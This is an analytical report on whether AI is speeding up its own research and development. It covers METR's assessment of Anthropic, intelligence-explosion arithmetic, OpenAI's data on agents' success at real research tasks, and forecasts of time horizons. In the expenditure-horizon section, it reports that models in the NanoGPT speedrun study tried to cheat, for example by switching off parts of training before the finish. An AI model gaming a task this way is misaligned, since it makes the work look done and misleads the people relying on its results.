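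*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level had halved about every 8 months, and the cost of running one about every 3.6 months. Forethought settled on about 6 months for both, or a fourfold gain each year. It judged that the number of researchers had probably grown more slowly than that, which puts r above 1. On this view, the first systems able to automate all AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months, using the same chips.

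This estimate of r is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving, and published figures range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If research effort doubles once a year, a threefold gain in efficiency gives an r of 1.6, a fourfold gain gives 2 and a tenfold gain gives 3.3. Efficiency figures also leave out abilities that no earlier model had, which Forethought thinks may matter more than efficiency gains.

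### Scarce compute and slow experiments

All of those values are above 1, but they are based on the assumption that people's work produced all the progress. AI companies have also bought far more computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas.

Suppose that research staff double once a year, while compute for experiments and software each double twice a year. If staff and compute matter equally, their combined input doubles 1.5 times a year, and each of those doublings yields 1.33 doublings of software. With the number of chips fixed, only the staff half of the input can grow, so the effective r is half of 1.33, or 0.67. The same history gave an r of 2 when all software progress was attributed to staff. Whether the loop speeds up or fades can therefore depend on how much experiments matter compared with the people who design them, and researchers have no agreed figure for this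 relative importance.

Forethought accepts that fixed compute would slow progress, but sees plausible ways around the problem. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They could also shorten training runs, which can take months. A method that needs half the compute can finish the same run in half the time. But a company that uses the saving to finish early gives up the stronger model that a full-length run would have produced.

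The supply of chips would keep growing, which makes a runaway loop more likely than the fixed-chip model implies. Even with r below 1, full automation would bring a large jump in speed, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it now has human ones. For the first few months, outsiders could hardly tell a one-time jump from the start of a runaway loop.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

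The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

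Anthropic gave METR data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these models included three that had finished training between July and October. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

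METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers *well-specified* tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear test of success.

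Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

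That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it means that METR's case rests largely on material outsiders can't see, although they can examine the AECI chart.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't make the line steeper. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but steady growth had already contributed to the old pace, so compute could have steepened the line only by growing faster.

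METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it calls this figure very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI's help would be about 1.18 times as fast. AI then multiplies that pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The often repeated claim that AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress therefore overstates a little the effect implied by METR's central figures.

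Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is redacted. Part of the public case is that the speed-up began in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, according to a podcast episode on the assessment by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so the timing is only weak evidence that AI started the speed-up. METR seems to argue that AI explains why the faster pace has lasted. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts they could have sustained it for a year.

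Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Fully autonomous contributions were still minor, though METR saw signs that they would soon matter more.

Another possible explanation for the faster pace is that Anthropic put more into its research. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this explanation, because companies can also buy more compute for experiments and more running time for AI agents. When a company spends ten times as much on Claude to write code and run tests, it is correct to describe this both as a rising input and, as METR does, as AI accelerating research. The role of spending matters for forecasting because the faster pace would last only as long as the company could keep raising its spending, unless the agents also improved enough to do more for the same money.

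*METR Time Horizons* predicted an industry-wide slowdown on similar grounds. METR looked for possible causes of a slowdown at Anthropic and found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would stop progress within the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as it received more information.

### A bigger model, or a company catching up

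Ord accepts the scores but attributes part of the gain to Claude Mythos's training run, which was much larger than those of its predecessors. Larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast, according to 80,000 Hours.

This is compatible with what METR found about compute. A company's compute can grow smoothly while its models benefit from it in steps, and a year that contains a big step will look unusually fast. In Anthropic's estimates from April 2026, progress sped up from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8 if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. If 7 of those points came from a one-off jump, the rest of that year's progress would be about 1.4 times the old pace. When the faster period instead began with Claude Opus 4.6, just before the jump, the new rate was 67.4 points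 a year, but that period is so short that the jump has far too much weight in the estimate.

A jump in AI capabilities and a faster pace of improvement could both be real. In a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. The exercise was informal and used few data points.

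The researcher Buck Shlegeris objects that this dispute concerns only the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. He is right, and METR says the redacted material made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. But outsiders can't evaluate that material, so 1.4 is still a fair reading of the public chart, and accepting METR's figure requires some trust.

METR's alternative analyses produced speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, though most were close to two. Including models from every developer gave one of the lower results, 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make its progress look small next to theirs.

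Naam also raises the related objection that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors. A company can do that quickly, without any help from AI, by adopting methods that others have already found. But it can't gain this way once it has caught up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's data include three internal models better than any the public has seen, which is hard to explain as catching up.

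Epoch's public index gives more support to the sceptics. GPT-6 Astra came out thirteen months after GPT-5 and scored 17 points higher. At the pace of 15 points a year that Epoch measured from 2024, the gain would have been about 16 points, and at double that pace about 32. So OpenAI's best public model shows almost no acceleration. Anthropic may have gained more from using AI than OpenAI has, or OpenAI's unreleased models may be further ahead, but there is little sign yet that the pace of progress has doubled across the industry.

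All these indices lean towards tasks that are easy to score, which METR counts among the reasons its estimate could be too high. OpenAI's data on real research work show slower gains, and Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released comparable data. METR also gives a reason its estimate could be too low. AI's progress on mathematics benchmarks hasn't sped up much, even though during the same period models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

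The assessment changed some informed people's minds. According to the newsletter thezvi, safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and now says he was seriously wrong.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the pace of progress. In August, the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

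The difference between 1.97 and 2 isn't meaningful when the confidence interval for the AECI runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report, concluded in early November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic reached the same conclusion in a later version of its stock-market filing, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

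Cotra argues that AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold. That is three times the old rate of algorithmic progress, because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. Cotra puts the required rate at two to three times the old one, to allow for uncertainty.

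Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the simple Cobb-Douglas formula from economics, in which the two inputs multiply and matter equally. If compute for experiments doesn't speed up, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster requires the square of that increase in labour, or four to nine times as much. Good ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she guesses that after several months it would take around ten times as much labour.

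The next table applies her formula, without that last adjustment, to the range of speed-ups in the dispute. It assumes that compute and algorithms contributed equally to the old pace.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of algorithmic progress | Boost to labour if AI caused the whole speed-up | Boost to labour if AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 2.0× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 2.4× |
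| 1.9× | 2.8× | 7.8× | 4.2× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× | 7.7× |

Across METR's plausible range, the boost AI gives researchers could be anywhere from 2 to 25. Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to Anthropic employees' estimate of about 12, but both are too rough for their agreement to be strong evidence that either is right.

The last step is the prediction that the acceleration will compound, which Cotra says naively implies superintelligence within a year. A simple version of the arithmetic shows where such a date comes from. Anthropic made two years of old-style progress in the twelve months to October 2026. If the next two years' worth takes six months, the following two take three months, and so on, the total is

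6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months,

which puts an infinite amount of progress before October 2027.

This result depends on the halving continuing, but METR observed only one change of pace, from about 1 to about 2, which can't show whether the pace will double again. In the model with r, that change could come from a feedback loop that keeps accelerating or from one that fades after an initial jump. METR saw some evidence that certain growth rates had increased further in recent months, and it found no strong diminishing returns. Both findings make continued acceleration more likely, and METR considers it a significant risk. But neither finding gives a value for r, and the details are redacted.

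Cotra herself calls the extrapolation naive, and it is best treated as a warning about how little time there might be if AI is greatly speeding up its own development. Even if the pace never accelerates again, forecasts based on Anthropic's old rate would still give dates that are too late, because the company would now make the same progress in half the time.

### Code counts, automation shares and staff polls

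Without METR's level of access, outsiders have to rely on figures that companies choose to release, and the most popular is the share of code written by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged (accepted into the company's software) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But writing code is only part of research, and a company where AI writes all the code might still wait just as long for experiments to finish. The share also can't rise above 100%, so it will soon stop changing whatever happens to research.

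Anthropic also found that its engineers each added eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for research. In every model he tried, coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

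How much extra code raises research output depends on the weight given to code and how much of the code is useful. Suppose that output is a weighted product of code and everything else, as in Cotra's formula. If code has half the weight, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. If code has a quarter of the weight, the factor is 8^0.25, or 1.7. If half the code is padding, so that useful code has risen only fourfold, those factors fall to 2 and 1.4.

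Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude led, so a model that overestimates AI's contribution would inflate the share, and switching to a new rating model could change the trend.

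Benjamin Todd, as quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-curve through the same points passes 90% around February 2027. Even full automation on this index wouldn't show how much faster research was going, since Claude might lead every project and still have to wait for chips.

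Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up are the weakest of these indicators. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model in October 2026 thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

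It isn't clear what a reported speed-up means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition, under which a fourfold speed-up means that Anthropic gains as much from AI as it would if its technical staff, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. In April 2026, the author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved this. An employee may also report a fourfold speed-up after finishing a coding task in a quarter of the usual time, which is a much smaller gain.

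The wording of a survey question can easily change the answer. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed both their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. Looking back, the same people put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR suspected that even the answers about value were too high.

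METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Better polls would still not help much in estimating the overall pace of progress. On Cotra's formula, a fourfold boost to labour makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast, and a twelvefold boost makes it 2.2 times as fast. Tripling the poll result therefore leaves the estimate within METR's plausible range.

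### The expenditure horizon

METR has also tried to measure AI's research ability directly, using what it calls the *expenditure horizon*. This is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first results.

METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and the time of the study, volunteers made 82 recorded improvements that cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that work costs roughly $2,500.

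METR then gave six AI models the contest's record-holding program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, but found most of them unoriginal. The models also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

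METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000, so even the best model was competitive only for a budget of just over 1% of that. This result is a useful check on the figures on code, because the contest measures actual improvements in training and counts the AI's mistakes against it. But it is only one contest, volunteers had already found most of the easy gains, and the estimate of human costs is very uncertain. The models were also older than the internal ones METR studied at Anthropic.

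The low figures are consistent with METR's assessment of Anthropic, because the models in the contest worked alone, while Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. A person who knows which tasks to give the AI could in theory do better than either could alone, though METR's earlier work found that people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it. Measuring the benefit properly would take a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI. METR says such an experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

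## Comparing benchmark trends with real work

In the NanoGPT contest, agents had a fixed program to speed up and a clock to measure the result. Most research at an AI company has no such fixed task or simple measure. In 2026, OpenAI and Google began publishing figures on how often agents finish tasks that company staff give them, and the agents do far worse on this work than benchmark trends suggest. Anyone who uses those trends to estimate when AI will gain a dangerous ability needs to know how large the gap is and whether it is growing.

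### Why benchmark tasks flatter AI

To turn a piece of work into a benchmark task, someone has to write clear instructions, supply everything the solver needs and build a program that checks the result. This settles many of the questions that make ordinary work hard, such as what to aim for and when to stop. METR's researchers admitted, in a passage Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring tends to reduce the need for "sensible value judgments".

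By contrast, a researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run has gone wrong, a task whose answer no program can grade. The request may leave out something the researcher takes for granted, the fault may be in another team's code, and each attempted fix may tie up expensive chips.

Training makes the difference larger because, as Epoch AI points out, developers have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, where work is easy to check. A model tested on a coding benchmark has therefore already been trained heavily on similar work. It can score well without cheating and still be poor at work for which no such training exists.

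Agents' results can vary greatly between kinds of task. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. But METR found the agents significantly weaker at challenges that called for strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. An agent planning a strategy can't check its work against anything like MirrorCode's original program, which defines what counts as correct.

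### OpenAI's records of its own research

The most detailed data on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on how the company's research staff use coding agents. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

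Success depended heavily on the kind of work. In the table below, the rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Those for technical questions and building environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

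| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models (inference and serving) | 25% |

The bottom row is surprising, since developers have trained models so heavily on programming. But this code has to work inside a large existing system, which makes the tasks much less self-contained than a typical benchmark task. They may also be longer than those nearer the top of the table.

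The human times for these tasks are estimates, because OpenAI didn't time people doing them. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report from September with the same main title, describes the original method. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated human time. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish and dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November figures use an updated version of the method.

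Leaving out uncertain outcomes could overstate the agents' success rate, because the outcomes of messy work are probably harder to establish. If a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks had uncertain outcomes and all of those were really failures, the success rate would be 37% instead of 46%. The classifier might also miss errors. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

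OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the success rates in the table would give an overall rate of 52%. If serving code then grew to 70% of the tasks, the overall rate would fall to 41%, even though the agents were no worse at either kind of task. A shift towards harder work would therefore hide some of the improvement, and the overall rate would exaggerate the improvement if staff learned to avoid requests that the agents were bound to fail.

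In the September data, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so the two sets of figures don't form one continuous series.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates from OpenAI's data that agents at OpenAI have an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes. He finds an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model.

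Naam compares these with the horizons that benchmark trends imply, using the rule that five ECI points double the 80% horizon. The benchmark horizons are roughly 8.8 hours, which is 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and 6.2 hours, which is 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overshoots by a factor of more than 100. He concludes that the famous charts may be right about benchmarks but are badly misleading about real work, and that the gap is growing.

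The benchmark side of his comparison is an extrapolation, since the longest 80% horizon he reads from METR's chart is four hours. It still looks about right. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon is a work week, and METR originally found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. That ratio would give Astra an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret this gap.

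### Two ways of timing a task

Much of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI measure a task's length. METR times skilled people who are new to the code. OpenAI's September report uses the time "a human would take" without specifying whether that person already knows the company's systems. If the estimates are for an experienced OpenAI researcher, the same work will look much shorter than it would in METR's data.

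METR once measured this difference on its own software, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Dividing Naam's two ratios by 5 leaves gaps of about sevenfold and eightfold, while dividing them by 18 leaves gaps of about twofold.

Naam acknowledges the problem and cites a factor of as much as ten, but replies that his gaps are far larger. However, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, and a factor of ten would account for 3.3 of them. If the factor is ten, then two thirds of the gap between the benchmark trend and OpenAI's data, measured in doublings, is not caused by AI doing worse at real work. The remaining gap, about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google, would still matter and is the better estimate of how much benchmarks exaggerate.

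The factor is uncertain because METR measured it on only a few tasks, and OpenAI's code may be harder or easier for a newcomer to learn. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by timing outside contractors and its own researchers on the same sample of tasks.

### Is real work improving much more slowly?

Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If so, the gap is widening, and real work would fall further behind the benchmarks each year. A constant 33-fold gap would keep it 20 months behind, assuming a doubling every four months.

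OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough test over a slightly longer period. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two ranges of task length are 170 and 339 minutes, one doubling apart. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 at the first length and −0.62 at the second, so doubling the length lowered them by 0.46. Fitting METR's curve to those two points gives a 50% horizon of 133 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The March success rates give horizons of 51 and 13 minutes.

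The 50% horizon therefore grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, or one doubling every 19 months. Naam's claim looks right at 80% but much too strong at 50%.

The 50% result is more reliable than the 80% result because the published success rates lie between 13% and 46%. The 80% horizon lies far outside the range of task lengths used here, so it depends on the shape of the curve. Agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). So even without a curve, we can conclude that the length of task they could handle at these modest success rates more than doubled in seven months.

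Naam already adjusted his 16-minute figure for failures that weren't the model's fault, such as ambiguous or impossible requests and errors in the agents' tools. He says the adjustment hardly affects his conclusions. We can check this by assuming that a fixed share of tasks is impossible for any agent and dividing OpenAI's success rates by the remaining share.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time of 80% horizon | Doubling time of 50% horizon |
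|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 5.0 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | 3.9 months |

He is right about the size of the gap, since even 44 minutes is far below the eight or nine hours that the benchmark trend implies. But he may be wrong about growth, because if one task in five is impossible, the 80% horizon doubles three times as fast as the unadjusted figures suggest. Impossible tasks lower the success rate however good the model is, and they lower it most at short lengths, where a capable model would otherwise succeed nearly every time.

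These figures come from only two ranges of task length, while Naam used more of OpenAI's data. They show how sensitive the answer is, but they don't replace his estimate. His adjusted horizon equals the unadjusted one in the first row, which suggests that agents fail at short tasks more often than the two-point curve predicts. This would happen if some of those tasks were impossible.

Even so, the gap has probably widened a little. If benchmark horizons doubled every four months, they would have grown 3.4-fold between March and October, while the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew 2.6-fold. The difference might be because people began delegating harder tasks. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't help settle the question.

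Companies that want to leave agents unsupervised need a high success rate, so Naam's pessimism is better supported for them than for researchers who check everything an agent produces.

### Work that needs judgement

Real research also includes work that no program can score, such as deciding which question to study. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested models on two kinds of such work, designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, and the models fell short on both.

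The models had nonetheless improved. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably low, since METR's staff found none of the designs useful. These two ratings show that models improved but not how fast, so nobody can forecast from them. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

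The philosophical task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test built on a set of rated arguments. METR (2026) had used it in September as one of five tasks for evaluating Opus 5.5 before release. Ratings make judgement measurable, but only by treating the raters' opinions as the right answer. Capable philosophers disagree, so a model with a low score might be reasoning badly or just weighing the arguments differently.

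Accounts from OpenAI's staff also suggest that the models have weak judgement. According to the Russian report, staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in post-training and safety said all the main ideas had come from people, although models helped to carry them out. Some pre-training specialists had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another still trusted his own sense of which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure he would keep that advantage for long.

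This weakness could delay some dangers more than others. An agent can clearly tell when it has broken into a computer system, so hacking is more like a benchmark than most jobs are. The benchmark trend may therefore hold fairly well for hacking, although a real attacker also needs the stealth that METR's agents lacked in June. The weakness could delay fully automated AI research more, because agents that can't tell promising research directions from poor ones could waste a lot of scarce compute on bad experiments.

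### More code, fewer extra releases

Field studies count what people produce, so they don't need to estimate task lengths. In a July 2026 study by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests at one firm doubled. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes to add to shared code. Twice as many pull requests means much more activity, but a one-line fix counts the same as a major new feature.

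Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Part of the difference may be that each release now contains more changes. But someone still has to decide what to build, test it and fix what breaks, and faster coding leaves much of that work as slow as before.

The two figures fit the weighted formula from the discussion of Anthropic's code counts if code has about a quarter of the weight, because 2.8^0.25 is about 1.3. The comparison is loose, since 180% is the top of a range and releasing software isn't the same as doing research.

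People's own estimates of the benefit tend to be higher, as in METR's survey of 349 technical workers. OpenAI asked a less direct question: what would 101 of its research staff give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A team that loses 40% of its people gets as much done as before if agents make everyone who stays 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive. Anthropic's employees claimed a factor of 12. The companies and models differ, and nobody at OpenAI had to give anything up, but people may answer more cautiously when asked what they would sacrifice.

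OpenAI's progress on benchmarks has sped up only slightly, if at all, despite far heavier use of agents. By October its agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. The company's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch's measure since late 2024. That is 17% faster, but TechRadar notes that the two indices use different benchmarks, which could explain some or all of the difference. Most of the growth in agent use is also recent, so any benefit may not appear until OpenAI finishes training its next models.

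## Turning a trend into a date

Whether AI progress has sped up by 17% or doubled, the arithmetic that turns a rate into a date is the same. Count how many times today's horizon has to double to reach the threshold, then multiply by the time each doubling takes:

waiting time = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current horizon).

In spring 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A work-month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, so reaching it would take log2(10.4), or 3.38, doublings. At 110 days per doubling, that is 372 days. The table repeats the calculation, with waits in days, for a work-year of 2,000 hours and for GPT-6 Astra, whose reported horizon of about 40 hours is METR's newest value.

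| Starting horizon | Threshold | Doublings | 89 days each | 110 days each | 131 days each | 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (spring 2026) | Work-month | 3.4 | 301 | 372 | 443 | 700 |
| 16 hours (spring 2026) | Work-year | 7.0 | 620 | 766 | 913 | 1,442 |
| 40 hours (September 2026) | Work-month | 2.1 | 184 | 227 | 270 | 427 |
| 40 hours (September 2026) | Work-year | 5.6 | 502 | 621 | 739 | 1,168 |

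The 110-day rate is reported from METR's November 2026 update. The 89-day rate is METR's January figure for models since 2024, and the 131-day rate is its January figure for models since 2023. The 207-day rate comes from the original study.

With a start date of 1 April for Mythos Preview and 3 September for Astra, the 110-day column gives April 2027 for the work-month and May 2028 for the work-year in both rows. This agreement does little to confirm the dates, because going from 16 to 40 hours in those five months is itself a doubling every 117 days, so a rate of 110 days was bound to bring the two rows together.

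Sixteen hours was also only a lower bound. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every wait in the first two rows is one doubling time too long. The 40-hour value relies on estimated lengths for the longest tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

It is a bit unclear what a system with a one-month horizon could do. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post by someone who works on METR's measure, compares such a system's work to a new employee's first project, or to what a researcher who has just switched teams could do in a month. The post's trend line reached one work-month at the end of 2027 if horizons doubled every four months, and at the end of 2029 if they doubled every seven. Extrapolating from Astra's horizon now gives November 2027 even at the slower rate.

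The post advises against extending either line much past a work-month. By then AI will probably be doing enough AI research to speed up progress, and growth in computing power may slow around 2030. The work-year rows are therefore much less reliable than the work-month rows.

### Which assumption moves the date most

An error in the threshold or the starting horizon adds or removes a fixed number of doublings. The next table shows how far some plausible errors would shift the date at the November 2026 rate.

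| Change | Extra doublings | Extra wait at 110 days each |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is ten times higher | 3.3 | 365 days |
| The task requires 80% success, with a horizon four to six times shorter | 2.0 to 2.6 | 220 to 284 days |
| The starting horizon is 2.3 times too high | 1.2 | 132 days |
| The benchmark overstates real ability threefold | 1.6 | 174 days |
| The benchmark overstates real ability 33-fold | 5.0 | 555 days |

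ErnestScribbler estimates that a consistent error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. Naam found a 33-fold gap between the benchmark trend and OpenAI's own work, which shrinks to roughly threefold if newcomers take ten times as long as experienced staff. Naam points out that under exponential growth even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. At 110 days per doubling, that takes two years.

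An error in the doubling time accumulates with each doubling, so it matters more for distant thresholds. Replacing 110 days with 207 adds 97 days per doubling. Starting from Astra's 40-hour horizon, that delays reaching the work-month threshold by 200 days and the work-year threshold by about a year and a half. A tenfold error in either threshold shifts its date by 365 days, assuming a 110-day doubling time. So a tenfold threshold error matters more for thresholds less than about 14 times today's horizon, and the doubling-time error matters more for higher ones.

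The last two rows of the table also assume that real ability grows as fast as benchmark scores. If it grows more slowly, the extra wait can be far longer. The two-point fit to OpenAI's success rates gave a 50% horizon of 133 minutes in October, doubling every five months. On that trend, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks would reach one work-month in May 2029.

At 80% success, the same data give a wait of almost 15 years if every task was possible, but under four years if one task in five was impossible. The estimates differ so much because both extend a poorly measured rate over eight or nine doublings, and neither is a usable forecast.

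### Reporting a range

A forecaster can account for these uncertainties in the date by giving each input a range instead of a single value. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the wait, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecaster then reports the distribution of waits. This method is called a Monte Carlo simulation. A small version can be done without random numbers.

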